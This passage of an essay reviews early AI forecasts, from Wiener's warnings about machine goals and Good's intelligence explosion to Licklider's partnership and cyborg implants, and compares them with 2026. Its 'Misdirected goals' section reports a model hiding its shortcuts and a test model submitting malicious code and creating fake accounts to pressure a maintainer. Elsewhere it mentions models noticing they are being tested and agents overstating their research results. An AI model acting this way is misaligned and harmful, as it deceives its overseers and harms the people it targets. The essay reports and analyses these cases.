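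Wiener's date was clearly wrong. It is harder to judge his claim about what happens when machines can do nearly all the work an average person can sell, because the claim can't be properly tested until robots can also do the work of a shop, a garage or a building site.

### The 1960 argument about control

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. Ashby had already argued that a machine could outplay its designer at chess. By 1960 Wiener had a working example, the checkers program Samuel had written at IBM.

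A simple program of this kind scores each possible move by combining measures such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener imagined weights of 10 for command, 3 for mobility and 2 for pieces. Suppose one move rates 5, 2 and 1 on these measures, and another rates 4, 3 and 3. The first wins by 58 to 55. If the program reviews its past games and changes the weights to 9, 4 and 4, the second wins by 60 to 57. Samuel chose what his program measured and how it learned, but not the weights it ended up with. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat him. Wiener later admitted that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could win again after some practice.

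Wiener made no forecast of his own about chess, but he reported that some of his friends expected a machine to play at master level in 10 to 25 years. In 1983 Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs, became the first machine to earn the title of master from the US Chess Federation. That was 23 years after Wiener's 1960 paper, just within the range his friends gave. Wiener had expected progress to come from learning, but Belle relied mainly on special circuits that searched well over 100,000 positions a second. The friends also expected people to lose interest in chess once machines played that well, which has not happened.

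Wiener next argued that although people may be able to understand any machine eventually, this is little help if they understand it only after it has finished. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the nerves do not report the position of the limbs, so the patient falls. A factory owner who has a working off switch but no timely information has the same problem. If a bottle factory makes 100,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, and the owner finds out six months late, about 18 million unsold bottles will have piled up.

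Wiener's factory is programmed for maximum productivity and achieves it, although the owner wanted profit. People now quote this part of his argument more than any other. His other example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. Enough real nuclear wars to provide the data would probably wipe out humanity, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning left out national survival, it might win on points with a strategy that destroyed the country. When a machine acts too fast to interrupt, Wiener wrote, people need to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they want. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, credits him with pointing out this risk.

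Finally, he argued that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and that nobody can have both completely. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have controlled a duller Roman master. This is the weakest step in his argument, because the slave had interests of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not show that a machine would acquire any. I. J. Good, who took up the question a few years later, simply made it a condition that the machine be docile. Wiener wrote that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than machines, even if that level kept rising.

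### Samuel's reply

Newspapers took up the warning, and Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces some of the headlines, including "Machines That Think Held Evil". In the main passage of his reply, quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules, and it can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed.

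Samuel was right that the machines of 1960 had no will and that the responsibility lay with people. But a bottle factory without a will can still ruin its owner if it is built to pursue a badly chosen goal, and a "subsidiary intention" is enough for that. Wiener and Samuel disagreed more about how much a programmer can foresee. Samuel had put the learning rule into his checkers program, but he could hardly have put in every good move it found, since he lost to it.

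His account fits today's systems less well than those of his time. Engineers choose the data, the training method and the measure of success, but they do not write the rules that a trained neural network follows. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that the advances of the past decade are closer to Wiener's programme of the 1940s than to that of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

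In 1981 Samuel still thought Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and called Wiener's later concern with automation almost paranoid. By then computers had done a great deal of good and no machine had started a war. But few computers learned much, so the two decades since 1960 had hardly tested his warning about learning machines.

### What *God and Golem, Inc.* added

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, the year he died, Wiener developed the comparison between machines and magic that he had used since 1949. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and gets exactly that, as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener pointed out that people usually avoid such results by checking their progress and changing course. If a machine does all the checking internally, the designer has to think of everything in advance. Wiener would not have wanted to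 ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over.

Wiener thought "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, were necessary but not sufficient. A designer can make a pump empty itself rather than explode when it breaks down, but only after recognising that it might explode. Wiener also worried about "gadget worshipers", people who hand decisions to a machine partly to avoid responsibility for them.

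His remedy was to keep people in the process. A translation program, for example, could offer an expert several versions of each sentence and learn from the expert's choices. He saw no prospect of linguists writing rules good enough for a machine to judge a translation, but thought a machine might one day learn enough from human instruction to work alone. This was a good guess, since translation programs improved greatly when engineers trained them on human translations instead of writing rules, and many people now use their output without having an expert check it.

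Wiener's forecasts about hardware were less accurate. He assumed that one transistor was equivalent to one nerve cell and would take up a cubic millimetre. He calculated that a computer to match the brain would then fill a sphere about 30 feet across, and in practice a fair-sized office building. Two of the Blackwell processors that Nvidia introduced in 2024 hold about as many transistors as that sphere, although a nerve cell does much more than a transistor. In the U.S. News & World Report interview he also said he had a "hunch" that computers would use memories made of substances like genes within about a decade. Researchers have since stored data in DNA, but this was far from practical use by the mid-1970s and is still too slow and expensive for ordinary computers.

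### Misdirected goals in 2026

No government is known to have let a learning machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of that decision. Wiener's more general warning about badly stated goals has held up much better. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The engineers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the model could avoid the penalty by not writing about them.

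The UK AI Security Institute reported a more serious case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a test in July, an AI model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm. In replays, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often described such attacks as harmful when asked separately. The testers had given it internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how often models do this in ordinary use.

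These cases support Wiener's argument about goals better than his argument about slaves. Newer models attacked less often in the replays, but they should have behaved worse if more intelligence always meant less obedience. They also remarked more often that they were in a test, so the institute's results don't show whether they had become more obedient or just better at noticing when they were being tested.

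## Perceptrons and I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1958 to 1970

Hardly any learning machines existed when Wiener and Samuel were arguing about them. The one that drew the most attention was the perceptron, which the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. Rosenblatt wired his artificial nerve cells at random and used training to determine which connections mattered, whereas McCulloch and Pitts had to choose the wiring of theirs in advance.

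### How a perceptron learns

In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a machine with three layers. A grid of light sensors feeds a middle layer of "association units" through random connections. These units form two groups, one for the answer "1" and one for "0", and the final layer gives the answer whose group sends the stronger signal. To train the machine, an experimenter shows it a square and forces the answer "1", which strengthens the units in the "1" group that the square has activated. The experimenter trains the "0" group with circles in the same way. A new square usually activates more of the units strengthened by squares than of those strengthened by circles, so the machine can often recognise a square it has never seen. Rosenblatt calculated that with 100 units in each group and 100 examples of each shape, it would be right 92% of the time on shapes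 it had seen and 85% on new ones.

Rosenblatt soon added a rule that changes the connections only after a mistake. Suppose a unit has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the total is above 0.5. We want it to fire only when A is 1 and B is 0. Both weights start at 0. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule adds 1 to the weight of every active input, and if it fires when it shouldn't, the rule subtracts 1 from those weights.

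| Active inputs | Total | What the unit does | New weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Stays silent (wrong) | 1, 0 |
| B | 0 | Stays silent (right) | 1, 0 |
| A and B | 1 | Fires (wrong) | 0, −1 |
| A | 0 | Stays silent (wrong) | 1, −1 |
| B | −1 | Stays silent (right) | 1, −1 |
| A and B | 0 | Stays silent (right) | 1, −1 |
| A | 1 | Fires (right) | 1, −1 |

After three corrections the unit gets every case right, and nobody had to work out the weights. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, gave a short proof that the procedure needs only a finite number of corrections, provided some set of weights solves the problem.

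### What the Navy and the press expected

The US Navy, which paid for much of the work, presented the perceptron to reporters in July 1958. They watched an ordinary IBM computer simulate a perceptron and learn, after about 50 tries, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine able to walk, talk, see, write, "reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", according to The Conversation's *We've been here before*. A few days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The Mark I, the room-sized perceptron machine, had 400 light sensors.

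Rosenblatt was more careful about dates than about abilities. He wrote that the perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands. He placed speech translation one stage further off, and thought later machines might write abstracts for libraries, land aircraft and describe new environments from a spacecraft. He did not expect practical applications soon, and did not know whether the next stage would take two years or ten. More than fifty years later, phones read handwriting and translate speech, using far larger networks. Robots can walk and talk, but none can build a copy of itself from raw materials, and nobody has shown that any machine is conscious.

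The British mathematician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague, was an early sceptic. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) noted that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and that nobody had properly reported the experiments. He credited Rosenblatt mainly with a good name, a lot of publicity and useful questions for mathematicians. But he thought the general approach was reasonable, and in the same lecture he made his first forecast of an artificial brain.

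### The 1969 critique and its reversal

A single unit of this kind cannot learn to fire only when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is active. To fire for either input alone, it needs a weight above 0.5 on each. The two weights then total more than 1, so the unit also fires when both inputs are active. McCulloch and Pitts's three-cell net avoids this problem because two cells process the inputs before the third combines their outputs. Rosenblatt's machine could also avoid it if an association unit happened to respond only when both inputs were active.

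In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved stronger limits. For example, if each association unit receives input from only a small part of a picture, no choice of weights will let a perceptron tell whether the figure is all in one piece. Minsky had himself built a learning network from about 300 valves in 1951. He and Papert also suspected that adding more layers would be fruitless, though they presented this as a judgement to be tested. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes a standard textbook's verdict that funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing. *Perceptrons* was probably not the only cause, because programs that manipulated symbols were already attracting researchers and money.

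Researchers still lacked a good way to train the middle layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. In 2012 a network trained this way won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most AI research soon moved to such "deep" networks. Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but they were wrong to suspect that extra layers would not help.

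### Good's four forecasts

Good published a forecast of a very intelligent machine at least four times between 1959 and 1970.

| Year | What Good expected | When | Cost he mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful" artificial brain | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 (about 1972 to 1989) | $100 million |
| 1962 | Machines that cause explosive progress in science | 1978 | About $500 million |
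| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century | $100 billion to simulate a brain |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years | – |

For the first estimate, Good assumed that people would build such a brain within 100 years, which he thought more likely than not.

Good argued from evolution in his short 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but humans had existed for only about a million of them, so Good inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. People could then develop a machine at that level into one with a baby's intelligence "at many times the expense", and a small percentage more would pay for a baby Newton. People would educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it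 to design a larger and more economical one.

The weak point in Good's argument is the assumption that whatever took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers. Good was partly right about the difficulty of matching a lizard, since robots still struggle with rough ground and cluttered rooms. But engineers did not have to solve those problems before building AI systems that proved hard theorems and wrote working software.

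In 1965, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defined such a machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Good now thought it more likely than not that one would be built by 2000. This was not necessarily a retreat from his 1962 estimate of 1978, because someone whose best guess is 1978 should also think success by 2000 more likely than not. By 1970, according to Muehlhauser, he had moved his estimate to a later date, 1994. The abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) predicts the machine "within a few decades" and proposes an association to deal with the dangers. Britain and the United States set up government institutes with a similar purpose in 2023.

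As of December 2026, no machine meets Good's definition, so all four dates were wrong. Good was a leading expert on probability, yet every range he gave ended by 2004. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious in 1963. He pointed out that simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells at best, while estimates at the time put the brain's total at some ten billion. Muehlhauser quotes Shannon as expecting nothing spectacular from this approach for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

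### The price of an artificial brain

Good's cost estimates changed even more than his dates. Muehlhauser gives the 1962 estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good based it on a cerebral cortex of ten billion nerve cells, which comes to about five cents a cell. He thought even this might be too much, because electronic parts would soon work a million times faster than nerve cells.

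In 1965 he assumed $10 for each artificial cell, 200 times as much. At that price, ten billion cells would cost $100 billion. The human brain has 86 billion by current counts, and that many would have cost $860 billion, more than the US economy produced in 1964.

Good doubted that anyone would pay for an ultraintelligent machine. He measured its value in units of the economist John Maynard Keynes, whom someone had estimated to be worth at least £100 billion to the world. The machine might be worth a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". But he thought investors would be unlikely to provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million (about $280 million), and perhaps not even that until the machine existed. That sum was less than a third of 1% of his own estimate of the machine's cost.

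Both prices were based on each artificial nerve cell being a separate piece of equipment. In today's networks the cells are numbers in memory, and one chip calculates the output of many of them in turn, so the price of a single cell hardly matters. These cells are much simpler than real ones, and the networks do not simulate a brain. Good was also wrong about investors, since technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres although none has built an ultraintelligent machine.

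He wrote that large computers would "surely" run at a billion pulses a second by 1980. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. Ordinary processors reached a billion in 2000.

### The intelligence explosion, step by step

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could, because designing machines is an intellectual activity and the machine would by definition be better at it than any person. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and so on, until human intelligence was "left far behind". Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge later used Good's passage to argue for the singularity.

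Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, because it surpasses them at everything. But to actually design a better machine, it would also need a motive, materials and permission. Good considered a selfish machine that refused to design its own replacement, and answered that it could improve itself by adding new equipment. The claim that one better machine would lead to a long series of them is harder to defend, because later improvements may not be as large or as quick as the first.

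The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in *The Singularity* (2010). His premises are that human-level AI will exist before long, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, and that AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that. Chalmers meant centuries by "before long" and decades by "soon after", and he allowed for "defeaters" such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Good's missed dates therefore do not refute his version. The last step assumes what he called a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

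Critics who expect diminishing returns deny that thesis. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but made-up percentages show how much the outcome depends on whether returns diminish. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. If every later successor is also 10% better than the machine that designed it, the fiftieth is about 117 times as good as the first machine. If each gain is only half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), improvement levels off at about 21% above the first machine, and there is no intelligence explosion.

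Chips are an example of progress becoming harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because the industry kept adding researchers. People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that machines could add researchers much faster than universities can, since a working AI system can be copied. The dispute then depends on whether research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), treated this as a question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

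The other main objection is that research takes more than thought. Suppose that in the 10% example the first redesign takes a year, and that each machine works faster in proportion to its ability. Fifty generations then take about 11 years. Suppose instead that half of that first year goes on making chips and running experiments, and that greater intelligence cannot shorten this work. Each generation then takes at least six months, and fifty take about 30 years. A more intelligent machine might reduce the six months by needing fewer experiments, but it would still need some. This objection is more a reason to expect a slower explosion than a reason to expect none. Good used "explosive" to mean far faster than any science had advanced before, and a hundredfold improvement in 30 years might still meet that definition.

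In 1959 Good also thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so there would be little time between having no very good machines and having many. He hoped that work on ordinary computers would lengthen this period and give people time to adapt. More than a billion people already use AI systems that fall short of his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, so the transition has been much longer than he feared, although its last part could still be quick.

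Good was never sure that building such machines would turn out well. In 1959 he mentioned both Utopia and the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1962 he wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would probably agree to merge. He opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good wrote in 1998 that "survival" should perhaps be replaced by "extinction".

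### The method Good expected

Good's forecast of how an ultraintelligent machine would be built has held up far better than his dates. In 1965 he expected the first one to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once, and to contain a very large artificial neural network. The network would learn the meanings of words through reward and correction, much as a child does, so nobody would have to write them all down. The machine would need to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good also wanted to connect it to a conventional computer and a large information-retrieval system.

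Today's leading systems fit most of this description. They are neural networks running on thousands of chips at once, people instruct them in ordinary language, and they run programs and search for documents. Reward plays a smaller part than Good expected, since the networks first learn by predicting enormous amounts of text. In 1962 he argued that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. The two abilities turned out to be closely related. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most chatbots, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation.

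Good's engineering details were mostly wrong. He suggested linking the artificial cells with tiny radio transmitters, and letting each connection strengthen or weaken at random in small steps. Backpropagation instead calculates which way to change each connection's weight. Engineers also didn't need his theory of how groups of brain cells store meanings. The forecast was about how people would build an ultraintelligent machine, so it can't be fully tested until one exists.

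### The fallback forecast

Good admitted in 1962 that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it probably did not. If it did, he wrote, people would have to be satisfied with machines that combined an immense memory with "a modicum of intelligence". They would be "fantastically useful" for finding information and would transform scientific research and trading. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

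Good's forecast describes the chatbots of 2023 remarkably well, although he gave no date for it. Whether the part about poetry came true depends on who judges. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported an experiment in which readers without special training could not reliably tell a chatbot's poems from those of well-known poets, and preferred the chatbot's. The readers seem to have liked poems that were easier to understand, which is not the standard Good had in mind. By December 2026 the forecast was too pessimistic about mathematics at least, because machines had found new proofs of famous conjectures, which takes more than a modicum of intelligence.

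### AI research done by AI in 2026

Good's argument starts with a machine that surpasses people at everything, but AI that speeds up only part of AI research could also quicken its own development. The strongest sign of this in 2026 comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On 22 November OpenAI published years of its own pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), using a measure called loss, which falls as predictions improve. The company thought it conceivable that AI would bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual formulas relating loss to computing power would suggest a slowdown.

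We would expect this acceleration early in an explosion, but we cannot tell from the loss figures how much of it came from AI. More chips, better data or a few good human ideas could also have contributed. The results come from one company, and a short burst of progress may not last.

A more direct test gave a less impressive result. In October, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they did not fully solve the task and already knew of the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two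 unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Agents do much better when they can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The faults were well defined, so the agents did not have to decide which problems were worth solving.

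Models still seem to have difficulty deciding which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they could choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, which is only just distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The estimated figure for people was 77%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

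## Cyborgs and human-computer partnership, from 1960 to today's brain implants

Good expected machines to surpass people. In 1960, a year after his first forecast, two American papers proposed joining people to machines instead. One described automatic devices placed inside an astronaut's body, and the other described a computer that could reply quickly enough to help a person at a desk think through a problem.

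### The astronaut as cyborg

Manfred Clynes, an engineer, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, worked at Rockland State Hospital in New York State. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. Because such a cabin is easily breached, they wanted to adapt the astronaut to space instead. They coined "cyborg" for a person adapted to a new environment with added devices. These devices had to work without conscious attention, like the body's own automatic controls, because an astronaut who must keep adjusting equipment to stay alive "becomes a slave to the machine".

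Their example was a 220-gram rat with a small pump under its skin. Water seeped through a membrane into a concentrated solution, which swelled and slowly squeezed out a drug. The pump weighed about 15 grams, about 7% of the rat's weight, equivalent to nearly 5 kilograms for a 70-kilogram person. Some versions could release a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days.

The rat's pump took no measurements, so the rat was not yet a cyborg in Clynes and Kline's sense. They proposed adding a sensor and a controller. To manage blood pressure, for instance, the sensor would take a reading, and the controller would compare it with a target and set the drug dose according to the difference. A thermostat uses the same kind of feedback. Clynes and Kline thought engineers could build such a system at once, provided someone worked out the best blood pressure for space.

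Their other ideas were bolder. Their answer to the problem of breathing in space was "Don't breathe!" A fuel cell running in reverse would split carbon dioxide and return the oxygen to the blood. A tube would carry purified urine back into the veins. The crew would hibernate on long voyages to save supplies, since each person otherwise uses about 10 pounds of oxygen, fluid and food a day, or 1.7 tonnes a year. If an astronaut became psychotic and refused treatment, someone on Earth could trigger an injection. Clynes and Kline gave no dates, but they expected people to know enough to build such control systems in the "not too distant future".

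A NASA-commissioned study of the cyborg idea appeared in 1963. According to Mullen's *Cyborg Astronaut Space Race Heats Up* (2010), the study covered organ replacement, drugs and hibernation, and concluded that replacing the heart, lungs and kidneys was not feasible with the technology of the time. An artificial kidney was then the size of a refrigerator. A 1964 LIFE magazine article, reposted as Orwell Today's *Cyborg Man*, names two specialists in space medicine who thought the cyborg both unworkable and repugnant.

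Official interest had faded by the late 1960s. According to Vice, Americans admired the Apollo astronauts as they were and would hardly have accepted cyborgs in their place. NASA also had to bring its crews home, and a body rebuilt for space might not do well on Earth. Hamilton Standard, the company that LIFE named as NASA's cyborg contractor, went on to build the life-support backpacks that astronauts wore on the Moon. The bubble has been good enough for the trips people have made so far. The longest lasted 437 days, and the proposed hibernation and closed-off lungs were meant for much longer ones.

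The control loop has been more successful in medicine. Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that measures glucose and a pump that adjusts their insulin with little attention from the wearer. But the loop replaces a function they have lost, while Clynes and Kline wanted to give healthy people new ones. Under looser definitions, almost anyone can count as a cyborg. Gilster, in *A bioengineered future in deep space*, reports that the historian Roger Launius includes people with pacemakers and ear implants. One ethicist whom Mullen interviewed said the process could have started with "furs and fire", which people were using tens of thousands of years before the forecast.

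The American science writer D. S. Halacy brought the word to general readers in *Cyborg: Evolution of the Superman* (1965). According to Wikipedia, its introduction described a "new frontier" that lay less in outer space than in the relation between mind and matter. In the subtitle, Halacy promised people superior to those evolution had produced, but they have not appeared. Surgeons now routinely fit artificial hips, pacemakers and ear implants, but hardly anyone would exchange a healthy part for one. The artificial heart is still mainly used to keep patients alive until a donor heart is available.

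### Licklider's partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted people and computers to work in close partnership without altering the body. In spring and summer 1957 he recorded how he spent the hours he thought of as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. He spent several hours converting their figures because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, and then saw the answer in seconds. He also noticed that he often chose problems because the clerical work was manageable.

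The log covers one person, and Licklider admitted that it was a poor sample, but it gives a rough limit on how much a computer could speed up such a person's work. If a machine did the clerical 85% instantly, the other 15% would take as long as before, so the work would go about 6.7 times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from help with the thinking itself. If the machine did the clerical part ten times as fast, the work would take 8.5% + 15%, or 23.5%, of the original time, making it about 4.3 times as fast.

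Computers of 1960 could not help in this way, because users had to specify a whole problem in advance. Licklider imagined a commander who formulates a problem one day, sees a programmer the next and gets 20 feet of printed numbers the following week, long after the battle. He wanted people and computers to work on a problem together while they were still defining it. The table compares his division of labour with the position in December 2026.

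| Task | Licklider's choice in 1960 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | People, "at least in the early years" | Mostly people |
| Forming hypotheses | People | People and AI |
| Turning a hypothesis into a model and testing it | Computers | Computers, often with AI writing the program |
| Searching, calculating and plotting | Computers | Computers |
| Recognising patterns | Computers in a "clearly secondary" role | AI, often better than people |
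| Judging the results | People, with simple evaluations by computers | Mostly people, except where a computer can check the answer |

Licklider based his dates on an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. He inferred that this left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500", a range so wide that almost no outcome could contradict it. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, but he expected the years before then to be the most creative in human history.

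Licklider's estimate of five years was about right for a few laboratories. By the mid-1960s about 30 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could use one computer at once from separate terminals. In 1968 Douglas Engelbart demonstrated a mouse, linked documents and shared editing on a screen. Licklider had also imagined that in 10 or 15 years "thinking centers" would combine a library with a computer and connect to one another by fast lines. The first four sites of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, were connected in 1969. Licklider was not a neutral forecaster, because from 1962 he ran the US Defense Department office that paid for much of this work. Most people got such tools only with the personal computers and the web of the 1980s and 1990s.

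He underestimated how much computers would be able to store. He thought that storing any large part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars. He therefore expected computers to hold only the figures and references, and people to go on using books for the rest. An ordinary disk drive now holds trillions of bits.

The Air Force estimate was far too early. The partnership has lasted about sixty years rather than fifteen, and it now extends to work that Licklider reserved for people, such as Alpöge's recent work with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But AI models have done poorly at choosing between research proposals, which suggests that Licklider was right to leave the judging to people, at least for now.

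### Kevin Warwick's warning and his implants

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading in England, became interested in cyborgs because he feared robots. In *March of the Machines* (1997) he argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, and that machines would dominate people for the same reason. The skull limits the size of a brain, but engineers can keep adding memory and processors to a machine. Warwick pictured a world in 2050 where machines ruled and kept people as labourers.

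His evidence included small wheeled robots that learned to avoid obstacles, much like Grey Walter's tortoises of the 1940s, but that ability falls far short of what governing the world would require. The argument also has the same gap as Wiener's comparison with slaves, because a machine could be more intelligent than people without having any goal of ruling them. The forecast that machines would surpass human intelligence looks much stronger in 2026 than it did in 1997, now that they outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work. The date he gave for machine rule is still 24 years away.

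Warwick thought that people could keep up with machines by joining with them, and he experimented on himself first. In August 1998 a doctor put a radio identification chip, sealed in a glass tube, under the skin of his arm. For nine days, computers in his building detected the chip as he walked around, and they opened doors and switched on lights for him. The chip was similar to those vets put in dogs. It had no connection to his nerves and would have worked just as well in his pocket.

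In the much more serious experiment of 2002, surgeons pressed an array of 100 tiny electrodes into the median nerve of Warwick's left arm, where it stayed for about three months. The array picked up nerve signals when he moved his hand, and he used them to steer a wheelchair and, over the internet, to work a robot hand. An ultrasonic distance sensor also stimulated the nerve, more often as an object came closer, so that he could sense obstacles while blindfolded. His wife had a simpler electrode in her arm, and when she closed her hand he felt a pulse. Warwick regarded this as a first step towards communication by thought, though a pulse carries very little information.

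Some critics objected to the publicity. When the Royal Institution chose Warwick to give its Christmas lectures in 2000, the computer scientist Simon Colton complained that Warwick was not a spokesman for artificial intelligence. The Register, a technology news site, nicknamed him "Captain Cyborg". Surgeons worried more about the currents he had sent towards his brain. Warwick told Mullen that he "could have gone crazy", and that it was probably a good thing he had not known all the risks.

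Warwick's ultrasonic sense is still one of the few cases of an implant giving a healthy person an ability people do not normally have, so it comes closer to Clynes and Kline's cyborg than a pacemaker does. He lost it when the array came out, and few people have followed him. In 2004, researchers in the BrainGate trials began implanting the same type of array in the brains of paralysed people.

### Brain implants in 2026

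A brain-computer interface records activity in the brain and uses it to control a device. In most implanted systems, electrodes sit in or on the motor cortex, which controls movement. The user tries to move a hand or to speak, and a program trained on earlier attempts translates the brain activity into a cursor movement, a letter or a word.

Few people have an implanted brain-computer interface. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) cites a count of 67 people in long-term trials from 1998 to 2023, and a broader count of 214 patients. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, announced in January 2026 that it had 21 participants, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*. A few months later, Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*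 put the number at 26. Even with trials by other companies and Chinese hospitals, the worldwide total of long-term users is probably in the low hundreds. By comparison, more than 244,000 people have benefited from deep brain stimulation, according to *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Those implants treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease and do not connect anyone to a computer in Licklider's sense.

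Sales of brain implants outside trials have only just begun. China approved an implant called NEO in March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial one on 13 July (Liu 2026, *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*). Its electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, and it helps people with damaged hand function move the hand again through an external device.

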